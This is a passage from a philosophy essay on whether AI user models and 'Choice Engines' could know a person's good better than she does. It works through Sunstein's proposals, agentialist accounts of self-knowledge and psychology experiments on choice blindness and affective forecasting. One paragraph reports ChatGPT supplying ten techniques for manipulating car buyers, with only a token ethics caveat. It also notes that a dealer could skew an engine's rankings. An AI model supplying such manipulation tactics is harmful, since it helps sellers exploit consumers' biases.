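5. So for many choices, an outsider with such a model will judge the person's good better than the person does.

McCord's summary of *Liberal AI* for Cosmos Institute comes close to this conclusion, listing the gaps in a person's information, her biases and what she will want next year among the things AI knows better than she does. In *AI, Behavioural Science, and Consumer Welfare*, Mills, Costa and Sunstein (2023) defend the third and fourth steps. They argue that AI will detect patterns that reveal biases nobody has yet identified, and familiar ones in new situations, so that behavioural scientists can fit their interventions to the person and the context.

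The step about similar people depends on records of how their choices turned out. A video service can find a thousand people who watched what Ruth watched, but it has no record of whether those who changed careers were glad they did. A pension provider has better data, at least about money, because it records what each account earned.

The fourth step also leaves out a drawback of personalisation, which is that the more closely people have to match Ruth, the fewer there are to learn from. Suppose a file covers 10,000 teachers who moved into sales, 30 per cent of whom regretted it. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on that figure would be about one percentage point. But Ruth is 41, teaches English and looks after her mother, and perhaps only 40 of the 10,000 resemble her in all these ways. If 30 per cent of those 40 regretted the move, the margin of error would be about 14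 points. Vectors help by adding information from people who are similar in other ways, but only if the similarities in the log matter for this decision. People who watch the same videos as Ruth may feel differently about sales. Only testing can show how well these methods predict individuals in practice.

Sunstein's own conclusion in *Liberal AI* is more modest than the fifth step, since he wants AI to respect people's autonomy and dignity and to leave them largely free to choose. He also doesn't think Mill's case was only about knowledge. McCord quotes him as saying that the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic "but the music is romantic".

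But Sunstein's hopes for personalisation are in some tension with one of his reasons for insisting on a high degree of free choice, which is that different consumers care about different things. That reason is strong as long as policy designers can't tell who cares about what. If personalisation worked as well as he hopes, a Choice Engine could account for those differences itself, and they would be a much weaker reason to leave the decision to the consumer. He would then have to rely more on autonomy and dignity, which don't depend on who knows best.

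### Buying a car with a Choice Engine

Suppose Ruth takes the sales job and needs a car to visit schools. She prefers a petrol car that costs $3,000 less than a hybrid. The hybrid would save her $800 a year on fuel for ten years. If we discount these savings at 4 per cent a year, they are worth about $6,490 today, so the hybrid would leave her about $3,490 better off.

She might still choose the petrol car because of present bias, which means giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of discounted future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. A buyer like that would value the hybrid's savings at between $1,040 and $2,530, which is less than the extra $3,000. (Sunstein's own example is a car that costs $800 more and saves $8,000 over ten years. That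 is such a good bargain that even these buyers ought to take it.)

Ruth would tell a Choice Engine how far she drives, how many boxes of books she carries and how long she keeps her cars, or it would estimate these from her records and those of other sales staff. It would calculate each car's lifetime cost and rank the cars as Good, Better and Best, or show one as "Best For You" and the others on request. Sunstein imagines a version called Keep It Simple, with little information and few options, and one called Tell Me Everything. The engine could let Ruth pick between them or start her with the one it predicts she would pick if she were informed and unbiased.

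A fuel calculator could show Ruth, from her mileage alone, that the hybrid is cheaper in the long run. The engine would need more information about her to conclude that her preference for the petrol car is a mistake. Gillingham's figures can't establish that, because they describe car buyers in general. A better test would be to show Ruth the ten-year costs. If she switched to the hybrid, she had probably overlooked them. If she still wanted the petrol car, she might be present-biased, or she might need the $3,000 this year to pay for her mother's care. A model with access to her bank account could perhaps distinguish these cases, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a bias.

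Sunstein admits that the evidence about car buyers is mixed. Some studies find that they respond to changes in petrol prices, which suggests that they pay attention to running costs. In other research, telling buyers a great deal about fuel economy didn't change which cars they chose. But one study found that many people buy standard cars when a hybrid would save them money and the standard car has no obvious feature to make up for it. He writes that present bias "has to be demonstrated, not simply asserted". He also acknowledges that neglecting next year's costs is a mistake only if the Ruth who buys the car is the same person as the Ruth who pays them. He accepts that assumption but doesn't argue for it.

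Governments already regulate on the assumption that car buyers misjudge their own interests. When the Obama administration tightened fuel economy standards, officials projected benefits of $633 billion over 15 years, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. Buyers could have had those savings without the rules by choosing more efficient cars, so officials could count them as a benefit of regulation only by assuming that buyers were failing to do what was good for them. Sunstein thinks such standards may be justified, because he favors freedom of choice unless there is strong evidence that it harms people's future selves. But he calls mandates crude and suggests that Choice Engines could replace or supplement them. An engine could recommend a hybrid to most buyers and a petrol car to someone who hardly drives.

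The engine could also account for harm to other people, for example by adding $100 to a car's cost for every ton of carbon dioxide it will emit. This isn't paternalism, since the aim is not Ruth's own good, but the car marked "Best" might no longer be the best one for her. Sunstein suggests that designers could let buyers see the ranking with and without the adjustment.

### The risks Sunstein names, and his safeguards

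Sunstein warns first that a Choice Engine may be too coarse. If it uses only a few facts, such as age and income, it will repeat the faults of one rule for everybody, and it may miss a particular person's tastes and values. He cites Rizzo and Whitman on this point, so he accepts that the knowledge problem they describe could remain when software replaces officials. This risk affects the fourth step of the argument, because the objection about averages still applies to a coarse engine.

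AI may also be biased. Sunstein points to evidence that language models show some of the same biases as people, and he thinks they may have others that nobody could anticipate. A present-biased engine would be a poor remedy for Ruth's present bias.

His third warning is about self-interested or malicious designers. An employer's retirement engine might enrol staff in plans that have high fees or suit the provider. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, and it gave him ten techniques, including showing buyers far more expensive cars first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the price, and adding a slightly more expensive but less attractive model to make the target car look like good value. ChatGPT also advised him to consider the ethics, but he notes that a seller could easily ignore this advice. A good user model would make such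 a guide more dangerous. If the model can detect that Ruth gives too little thought to future costs, a Choice Engine can draw her attention to fuel bills, but a dealer can use the same information to sell her an expensive loan.

Sunstein wants governments to update consumer protection law to deal with these dangers. He suggests it might restrict dominated options, which are worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none, as long as it is clear which options these are. It might also restrict hidden features such as undisclosed fees. Neither rule requires anyone to know Ruth better than she knows herself, since a regulator can identify a hidden fee without knowing who will pay it.

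These rules would do less to stop a dealer from skewing the ranking. A dealer could give more weight to the cars with the highest profit margins, so that one of them came out as "Best For You". That car might have no hidden fees and might beat its rivals in some respect, such as boot space, so it would break neither rule. Ruth couldn't detect the change from her list. To find it, a regulator would have to inspect the weights, or compare what the engine recommended to many buyers with what each had asked for.

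## The case that knowing what one values differs in kind from prediction

To rank cars for Ruth, a Choice Engine needs a figure for how much $3,000 this year matters to her compared with fuel savings in later years. A good enough user model might estimate this from her bank records. Some philosophers think Ruth does something different when she says what matters to her. On their view, she is making up her mind rather than investigating it and reporting what she finds, so nobody else can do it for her, however well equipped they are to investigate.

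McGeer (2007) describes the picture of the mind that these philosophers reject. In it, a person's mind already contains states, and philosophers have to explain how the person learns about them and why her way of learning is so much better than other people's that her word should carry special weight. If that picture is right, Ruth keeps her first-person authority only as long as her judgments about her own mind are more accurate than anyone else's, and a user model might become more accurate than she is.

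### How people know what they believe

The alternative starts from an observation by the British philosopher Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). When people are asked whether they think there will be a third world war, they consider the same things as if they were asked whether there will be one, such as alliances, weapons and recent crises, rather than inspecting their own minds for a belief about war. Philosophers call this transparency, because people seem to look through the question about their belief to the question about the world. Andreotta, who defended the transparency method in his doctoral thesis, contrasts it with traditional accounts in which introspection means looking inward.

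If a friend asks Ruth whether she thinks the publisher will survive the year, she will think about its sales and debts. A user model could answer the same question by counting her cheerful remarks about the company, without any information about its finances. Both answers might be "yes", but the model's would be based on facts about Ruth rather than facts about the publisher. She could use the model's method on herself, by rereading her own messages and concluding that she must believe the publisher will survive. That would be strange, because it wouldn't help her judge whether it will.

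Transparency alone doesn't show that self-knowledge differs in kind from other knowledge. In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Alex Byrne treats knowing what you believe as an inference that follows a simple rule: if something is so, believe that you believe it. The rule is very safe because anyone who applies it must already believe the thing is so. On Byrne's account, people still discover what they believe, though by an unusually reliable method.

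### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran draws a more ambitious conclusion in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argues that thinking about the world can tell people what they believe because a person who weighs the reasons for a belief is deciding what to believe. He extends this to many other attitudes, including wants.

1. She asks herself whether she wants the sales job.
2. She treats this as the question of whether the job is worth wanting, and thinks about the salary, the travel and her mother.
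3. She concludes that it is worth wanting.
4. Her wants about such things follow her judgement, so in reaching this conclusion she comes to want the job, or goes on wanting it.
5. She can therefore say "I want this job" without having observed herself.

The argument depends on step 4, and most of the objections are to that step. The argument also covers only some desires, those that people have for reasons. Moran distinguishes these from brute desires such as thirst, which people feel without first deciding that water is worth wanting.

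On this account, Ruth's avowal commits her to something. If a colleague asks why she wants the job, she should be able to point to something about the job, such as better pay. Looking at the advertisement every night would be good evidence that she wants the job but an odd reason for wanting it. If she turns the job down without having changed her mind, the colleague can fairly ask what happened. *Expressing First-Person Authority* holds that people who openly say such things are making assertions, whether or not they set out to report anything, so Ruth's statement can still be false.

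When Ruth says "I will probably quit", she could be making a forecast or committing herself to a decision she has nearly reached. A forecast might rest on how badly she sleeps in term time and how many of her colleagues left after a year like hers, and she could make it while thinking that quitting would be a mistake. A decision rests on her reasons for quitting, and "probably" then means that she hasn't finished weighing them. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) draws a similar contrast between "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. If Ruth forecasts that she will quit and then stays, her forecast was wrong, but if she decides to quit and then stays out of timidity, the fault lies in her staying.

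A model can predict a person's decision, perhaps better than she can, but it can't decide for her. Even if a pollster knows with near certainty how Ruth will vote, she still has to choose. His forecast doesn't help her much with that, because learning that she will probably choose the incumbent gives her no reason to do so.

But people who only decide and never forecast can fool themselves. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and feels his resolution dissolve as he approaches the table. If the gambler looks only at his record and waits to see whether he will play tonight, he no longer treats the choice as his. If he ignores his record, he will probably lose his money. He would do well to leave his bank card at home, so that he acts on the forecast and still makes the decision himself.

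If Ruth answers "do I want this job?" by deliberating, she may form a new want instead of discovering one she already had. Nishi Shah and David Velleman made this point about belief in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), where they separated asking whether to believe something from asking whether one already believes it. According to one of Doyle's abstracts on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, empiricists say that people know their own attitudes by something like observation or inference, while agentialists insist on a close connection between knowing an attitude and actively forming it in response to reasons. An agentialist can admit that Ruth has no special authority over whether she wanted the job last March. Her messages from March may well be better evidence than her memory. But whether to interfere with her usually depends on what she wants now.

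### Doyle on verdicts about people like you

*Listening to algorithms* starts from the sense that handing an inquiry into one's own mind over to AI is out of place. Doyle tries to explain this unease by comparing the practice with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, he writes, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence. He argues that agentialism can explain why they would be entitled to this in the case of their own minds, and he counts this in agentialism's favour.

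Most jurisdictions in the United States use statistical risk tools to guide decisions about defendants before trial. These tools grew out of estimating a person's chance of rearrest from how often similar people were arrested again. Many people feel that showing something is true of many people just like a defendant doesn't show it is true of the defendant. Legal philosophers illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, one stands aside, and nobody can tell which one. A prisoner charged at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court should not convict him on that basis. They would accept an eyewitness who was right 95 per cent of the time, so the problem can't be that the probability is too low.

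Suppose Ruth's assistant tells her she doesn't really want the sales job, because 92 per cent of users with her pattern of messages turn down such jobs. She might answer that she could be one of the other 8 per cent. The prisoner could say something similar, but on an agentialist view she can go further. By the time he was charged, he could no longer change whether he had attacked the guard, but whether she wants the job depends partly on what she concludes when she thinks about it, so she can make herself an exception. The 92 per cent also had to make up their own minds, and Ruth still has to make up hers even though she knows what they decided.

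The comparison with criminal law is imperfect. Convicting the prisoner is wrong partly because the court will punish him, and an assistant that only tells Ruth something hasn't punished her. The assistant may also have better evidence than the prosecutor, because it can draw on her own messages as well as other people's. If the unease were only about statistics from other people, a sufficiently personal model would remove it. Agentialism implies that some of it should remain, because even a perfect record of what Ruth has wanted up to now doesn't settle what she should want.

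Not everyone shares the unease. Several people who tried Dawn, the program that inferred motives from screenshots, were pleased with what it told them. And a person can feel entitled to count as an exception without being one. If 100 users with Ruth's pattern all insisted that they wanted the job, and 92 of them then turned it down without learning anything new about it, most of them would seem to have been wrong about something.

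### Whether a machine could be an authority on someone's mind

Doyle took up the broader question in *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?*, in the 2026 volume of *Erkenntnis*. Ning Fan responded in the same journal in 2025 with *Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds*, and Doyle's reply, *Don't Take their Word for it*, is forthcoming. Doyle is also working on a paper called *First-Person Authority is Not Epistemic Authority*. These titles contain two separate claims. Fan's is that AI is not an epistemic authority on people's minds, in which case it can't displace them as the authority. Doyle's claim that first-person authority isn't epistemic would, if true, allow AI to know a great deal about people's minds without displacing them.

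An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone or something whose conclusions a person has reason to trust over her own. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a theory that someone or something is an authority for a rational person when she judges that it can reach a more accurate conclusion on the issue than she could alone. This is how patients treat doctors and how most people treat calculators. By that test, a model could easily be an authority on whether Ruth will resign by next June.

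*Experts or Authorities* (2024) objects that accurate predictions don't make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding. Replying to a similar objection in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say the comparison with human experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. For predictions, their point is more useful. A thermometer understands nothing, but Ruth would still believe it over her own sense of whether she has a fever. Understanding matters more when the AI's verdict is that she doesn't really want the job, because she will ask why not, and a list of correlations would give her no claim about the job to agree or disagree with.

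The claim that first-person authority isn't epistemic looks attractive because authority based on better access to one's own mind could be lost. *Brainreading of perceptual experiences* describes the traditional view, dating back to Descartes, that people have privileged access to their own conscious experiences and so have more authority over them than anyone else. If you report seeing a pink elephant, there may be no elephant, but nobody is entitled to deny that you are having the experience. Brain imaging might one day let a scientist know what you are seeing as well as you do, or better, and any authority based on better access would then disappear.

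Like Doyle, Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, separates first-person authority from self-knowledge. Winokur describes this authority as a special deference that others owe a person when she says what mental state she is in. But the deference needs justification, and it would be hard to justify if her statements kept turning out false. Wolfgang Barz doubts that anyone has given an account of first-person authority that is both correct and philosophically significant, and he argues that Doyle's and Winokur's attempts both fail.

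Agentialism justifies deferring to people about their own minds without assuming that they have special access to them. When a waiter asks Ruth what she wants to drink, he defers to her answer because the choice is hers, even if he had guessed it from her face. This justification works well for decisions and for attitudes that people form by weighing reasons. It doesn't cover seeing the pink elephant, because nobody decides what to see. So brain imaging threatens people's authority over their experiences more than a user model threatens their authority over their aims.

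### Razinsky on self-understanding

Razinsky also thinks that algorithms can't know people better than they know themselves, but he bases this on the nature of self-understanding rather than on people deciding things. He prefers the term "self-understanding" because he means a continuing activity with no final result. Two features set it apart, which he regards as aspects of the same thing. The first is engagement. What happens to people matters to them, and they absorb it into their memories and feelings, which change what it means. The second is reflexivity. He means that the person who knows is also the person known, and that how people see themselves helps to make them who they are.

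On this view, a model has data only about what leaves a trace. It might log that Ruth opened her draft letter of resignation from a school four times after midnight, and it could estimate from her typing that she was anxious. But it would not have data about what the letter meant to her, which might have to do with her father, who taught at the same school.

Razinsky's main example comes from Harari's 2018 conversation with *Wired*. Harari said that he realised at 21 that he was gay, and that an algorithm tracking his eyes on a beach could have detected it when he was 14. Razinsky accepts that the algorithm might have known something earlier. But he denies that it would have known the gayness of the 21-year-old, because coming to understand oneself as gay, with whatever resistance or relief that involves, is part of what being gay is for that person. He adds that people are not simply whatever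 they take themselves to be.

This is more convincing about an identity than about an attraction. A boy of 14 who keeps looking at men is presumably attracted to them already, whatever he thinks, and that could matter a great deal if he later considers marrying a woman. Razinsky himself cites Ursula Renz, who separates knowledge of one's current states, of standing attitudes (beliefs, values, aims and preferences), of dispositions (character traits and capacities), and of being subject to the human condition. She thinks people have a first-person privilege for their current states and standing attitudes, but tend to learn about their dispositions from outside, for example from what others think of them. Being attracted to men looks more like a disposition than an opinion, so on Renz's scheme an outsider might well notice it first.

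Razinsky then grants that people know themselves badly and are easy to manipulate. He doesn't think this helps the case for algorithms, because on his view a person's failures of self-knowledge are part of who they are, and knowledge that bypassed them would miss the person. He concludes that algorithmic knowledge can be vast, and can even outperform a person's own, but remains foreign to them and so can't count as "better". Someone who favours Choice Engines could accept nearly all of this and still hold that such foreign knowledge sometimes leads to better choices than the person's own.

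Razinsky also quotes Moran's remark that self-knowledge is "a very different thing from the knowledge of others", but their views fit together poorly. Moran's argument assumes that people's attitudes mostly follow their reasons. Razinsky regards the independent, rational subject as a myth, and says he would "definitely concede" that algorithms know better where that subject is concerned. If people are as he describes them, step 4 of Moran's argument will often fail.

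*Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* makes the related criticism that digital platforms exclude self-reflection, unlike earlier media through which people came to know themselves. This criticism fits video rankings, which nobody explains to the viewer. It fits Dawn less well, because Dawn's designers showed participants the statements about them and asked what they thought. Whether a user model leaves room for reflection seems to depend on how its designers use it.

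### Cassam's objection

Quassim Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) argues that philosophers in this tradition concentrate on trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, when they should be explaining the more substantial kind that people want. His examples include knowing that you are generous, that you are not a racist, and that a change of career would make you happy. People get such things wrong, sometimes for decades, and Cassam thinks they can learn them only from evidence about how they behave, feel and think.

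Cassam also doubts that the method works for human beings. As he reads the view, I find out what I believe or want by asking what I ought rationally to believe or want. That question is often harder, and its answer tells me about my actual attitudes only if they are as they ought to be. Cassam calls a being whose attitudes meet this condition *homo philosophicus* and contrasts it with actual human beings. He uses Krista Lawlor's case of a woman who wonders whether she wants another child. She infers that she does from how she feels as she puts away her son's baby clothes and from what she catches herself imagining, not from a list of the merits of larger families.

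Defenders of transparency have a fair reply to the complaint about hard questions. Ruth can just think about what is good and bad about the job, as most people would, without asking what a rational person in her place ought to want. The defenders should concede the point about character, but this does little damage to their view. Concluding that generosity is worthwhile doesn't make anyone generous, so a record of what Ruth gives away is better evidence of her generosity than her opinion of herself.

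Values are harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about how people know them. Renz counts them among the standing attitudes that a person knows in a first-personal way, while Cassam treats knowing that you are not a racist as knowledge of your values and says it takes evidence. Suppose Ruth says she values time with her mother more than money, and her calendar shows that she spent the last six weekends on paid tutoring. An agentialist would say that the calendar shows how she has lived, while her statement expresses what she judges important. If they conflict, she can cut back the tutoring or admit that she cares more about money than she thought, and the calendar can't determine which she should do.

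That reply works for six weekends but would not work for twenty years. If someone says all her life that she treasures her mother's company but never visits, although she easily could, her sincere judgement that this is a good value isn't enough to make it hers. Valuing something seems to involve both judging it good and being willing to give things up for it. Ruth has a special standing to make the judgement, but she has to learn from her conduct how willing she is, and a model with a full record of that conduct may estimate her willingness better than she does.

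### Attitudes that persist against one's judgement

Some attitudes don't change when people change their minds. A man can be certain that a spider is harmless and still be afraid of it. Ruth might conclude that leaving her pupils isn't disloyal and still feel guilty for months. If she tried to find out whether she felt guilty by asking whether she had done anything wrong, she would mistakenly conclude that she didn't feel guilty.

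Moran acknowledges such cases. He describes someone in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from the analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence, that she feels betrayed by a family member. When she asks herself whether that person did betray her, she finds no reason to think so. She can attribute the feeling to herself, as she might to a stranger, but she can't avow it. Moran regards this as a kind of alienation, and thinks she would recover her ordinary authority only if the feeling came to depend on her reasons.

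This reply keeps the account consistent but narrows it. When a person's attitude no longer follows her judgement, an outsider may be the better judge of that attitude. Ruth would also need a way to tell which of her attitudes are like this, and she can't tell by considering whether each one is justified. If she has announced every August since 2019 that she wants to leave teaching but has never filled in an application, that is a reason to doubt that her wants on this subject follow her conclusions. Experiments suggest that people are often wrong about why they act as they do, so she can't assume that such cases are rare.

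A defender can answer that Ruth's record is evidence about whether this year's decision will last, and that she can act to make it last. She could tell the head teacher today, much as the gambler leaves his card at home. But I find no answer in Moran's argument for a person whose judgement no longer affects what she wants, so we should treat that person's statements as one more piece of evidence.

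### Knowing what one values and knowing what is good for one

Ruth could have complete authority over what she values and still not know her own good. People value many things besides their own welfare. She might stay at a failing school because she thinks her pupils need her, even though she knows it will make her own life worse. She might also value something because of a false assumption, as she would if she valued a publisher for its prestige without knowing that its reputation had collapsed.

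How much this difference matters depends on the theory of well-being. On a desire theory, an outsider can't work out what is good for Ruth without knowing what she wants, and if she hasn't made up her mind, part of the answer doesn't exist yet. The outsider could predict her decision, perhaps correctly, but would be guessing at something she can settle. If hedonism or an objective list theory is right, her good depends much less on what she decides.

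The argument from transparency therefore supports only part of the epistemic premise. It gives a reason to think that outsiders need Ruth's own answer about how to weigh the things that matter to her, and can't substitute their forecast of it, but it doesn't show that she is better than a model at predicting her salary, her mood or her resignation. To keep the whole premise, someone would have to say that most of what there is to know about a person's good is how to weigh what matters to them. That is more plausible when Ruth is choosing between two careers she understands well than when she is choosing between two pension funds.

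### Weighing a model's verdict or deferring to it

Ruth can use a model's output without letting it replace her judgement, though sometimes it would be sensible to let it. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when we take someone as an authority on a question, their belief should replace our own reasons rather than be added to them. Critics say we should keep all our evidence and give the authority's opinion the weight it deserves.

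The case for replacement is strongest where the model is clearly more reliable and Ruth can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose a Choice Engine is right 95 per cent of the time about which of two cars will cost her less, she is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 comparisons they will disagree about 23 times, and the engine will be right in 19 of those. If she overrules it whenever she feels sure, she will probably do worse than if she always followed it. She should overrule it when she has a fact it lacks, such as that her new employer pays for petrol.

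A forecast of regret is better suited to being weighed as evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would regret the move. The assistant predicts that she will, and in past tests it made that prediction for 80 per cent of the people who regretted such a move and 30 per cent of those who didn't. Out of 100 people in her position, it would predict regret for 24 of the 30 who would regret moving and 21 of the 70 who wouldn't. Her chance of regret is now 24 in 45, or about 53 per cent, provided that those rates hold for people who know what she knows. That is a good reason to think again, but she still has to decide whether the salary is worth that risk.

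"You don't really want this job" is different from both, because it is about Ruth rather than the job. She can't weigh it alongside the salary and the travel as a reason against taking the job. She can ask why the assistant concluded this, then reconsider the job with the answer in mind. *Track Thyself* (2024) starts from the premise that people have practical and ethical reasons to seek self-knowledge, and considers whether they should use technology to do so, including the profiles behind recommender systems. The agentialist view is compatible with using technology this way. If the assistant points out that Ruth only mentions the job after a bad day with her Year 9 class, she may realise that she wants a different timetable.

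Doyle (2019), in *Deferring to Others about One's Own Mind*, helps explain what Ruth loses by simply taking the assistant's word. He starts from the view that there is something less than ideal about believing an act to be wrong only because somebody told you so, and argues for a similar view about attitudes that respond to reasons. On his account, knowing such an attitude in the first-person way involves finding it intelligible from one's own point of view as well as knowing that one has it. If Ruth accepted on the assistant's authority that she resents her head teacher, she might be right and still have no idea what there was to resent. She would then be poorly placed to decide whether to forgive him, complain or drop the matter.

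People do learn about themselves from experts such as therapists, however. Doyle's *Aiding self-knowledge* (2019) asks why an expert who knows something about a person's mind often can't just tell her. He answers that the expert sometimes knows about attitudes the person doesn't hold yet but would hold in the right conditions, and she has to arrive at those herself. This fits what a good therapist does, but it makes an assistant's verdicts hard to check. If Ruth comes to agree that she never wanted the job, the assistant may have helped her see it, or may have talked her into it.

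## How well people know their own motives, feelings and future choices

Psychologists can test some of what people say about themselves. They can secretly change something that affects a choice and see whether people mention it when explaining the choice, or they can record people's predictions about themselves and compare them with what happens. People have done badly in both kinds of experiment, though the questions were usually about minor matters such as stockings, jam or daffodils rather than major ones such as careers.

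### Explaining a choice

In the best-known of these experiments, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the right-hand pair to the left-hand one by almost four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. Drawing on this and many other studies, Nisbett and Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain a choice by naming whatever cause seems plausible, and that these explanations are often right because plausible causes are often the real ones.

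Another of their experiments supports this account of where explanations come from. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same, so the readers explained their own reactions no better than people who had to guess.

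The epistemic premise compares people with outsiders, and in these studies the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' explanations. They found the effect of position only by comparing many people's choices, and watching one shopper more closely wouldn't have revealed it. They do imagine an outsider who knows a person's history intimately and knows what was affecting her at the time, and a user model might come close to that. But they suggest only that such an outsider could know the workings of her mind as well as she does.

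Later research has challenged parts of their view. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but add that no programme of experiments had continued its work. Critics who reanalysed a companion study found that its subjects had some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also relied on research into cognitive dissonance, in which people who freely write an essay against their own opinion supposedly move towards the essay's position without noticing. Many laboratories repeated a version of that experiment and did not find the predicted difference between free and pressured writers, as Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss in *When Replication Fails*. The stocking result doesn't depend on dissonance research.

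A philosophical objection is that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have confused the causes of a decision with the decision, and that people could be expected to introspect only the decision. A shopper who doesn't know that the stockings' position swayed her still knows which pair she judged best. Likewise, Ruth may not realise that she wants the sales job partly because she saw the advertisement after a bad lesson, but she can know that she wants it. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this in 1977, when they wrote that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do.

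The objection is sound, but causes can still matter to someone deciding what to do. If the shopper learned that she had picked the right-hand pair because it was on the right, she would no longer have a reason to pay more for it. Ruth might also want to know about the bad lesson before she resigns.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that any particular shopper had given a false reason. A Swedish team found a way to detect false reasons given by individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, for some pairs, asked for reasons. Three times with each person, he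 used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants objected at once to 13 per cent of the 354 swaps. Including those they reported noticing in interviews afterwards, they detected at most 26 per cent. For the rest, they generally explained why they had chosen a face they had just turned down, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

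People also miss swaps when they choose by taste or smell, not just when they choose between faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people taste jams and smell teas, and they detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

However, people may notice a swap and not report it. Most don't expect an experimenter to hand them the wrong picture, so they may blame themselves or keep quiet out of politeness. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested this with 77 students. Halfway through, a fake Windows error stopped the experiment for two of the three groups. An actor playing a researcher fixed it confidently for one group, and for the other while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44 per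 cent of those who had seen the seemingly incompetent researcher reported it, against 11 per cent of those who had seen the confident one. A control group that saw no error reported 18 per cent of its swaps overall, so the basic effect replicated. In two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, doubts about the experimenters also made people more likely to report a swap, but only the first swap after the doubts were raised.

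*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) poses a more serious challenge. Researchers in Tübingen asked 41 people which of two colour photographs had scored higher in a competition, and swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped trials. Counting both these answers and the earlier objections, participants identified 92 per cent of the swaps. Of the ten people who had never objected during the trials, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons anyway. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened more after swaps than after normal trials, even for swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time.

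The researchers call this conclusive evidence that people notice the swaps but don't say so. The evidence is strong for colour photographs but weaker for faces. When they repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits, participants objected to 60 per cent of the swaps and identified only 72 per cent by either measure. Eight swaps also give people more chances to become suspicious than three do, and only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that his own interviews had ruled out people staying silent because they were afraid to mention something odd.

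The original figure of 13 per cent probably exaggerates how often people fail to notice. But the Tübingen study gives another reason to distrust explanations, because several participants knowingly justified choices they had not made. If an assistant recorded Ruth's choice wrongly and asked her to explain it, she might give a fluent answer, which the assistant might then treat as confirmation.

People may also know more about their choices than they usually report. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and others in which participants detected 33 per cent of swaps in the ordinary procedure, but 80 per cent after an interview that helped them recall how they had decided. In the Tübingen experiment with colour photographs, each extra point of confidence in a choice, on a nine-point scale, raised the odds of an immediate objection by almost half. Someone who is nearly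 indifferent between two faces has little reason to remember which one she picked, so her failure to notice a swap tells us little about someone who has thought for months about leaving her job.

### Predicting one's feelings

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own future feelings affective forecasts. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued since the 1990s that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked junior academics how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied a permanent post. The junior academics expected the decision to make a large difference, but those who had already been through it reported being about equally happy whether or not they had got the post.

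Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that question wording produces part of this error. If researchers ask people how they will feel about losing a job, and later ask how they feel in general, the two answers will differ even if the forecast was right. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the error remains when researchers word both questions alike. The dispute is mainly about how large the error is.

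Efforts to teach people to imagine the future better have had disappointing results, according to a project summary on the grants database Grantome. The project's researchers proposed that people ask someone who has been through an event instead of trying to imagine it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this idea with five-minute speed dates.

1. Each woman received one of two things before forecasting. Time describes them as either a photograph and short profile of the man, with details such as his height and favourite film, or a single number from 1 to 100, which was another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed a date with him.
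2. She predicted how much she would enjoy her own date with him.
3. She then saw whatever the other group had seen, so that every woman went into her date with the same information.
4. After the date, she rated how much she had enjoyed it.

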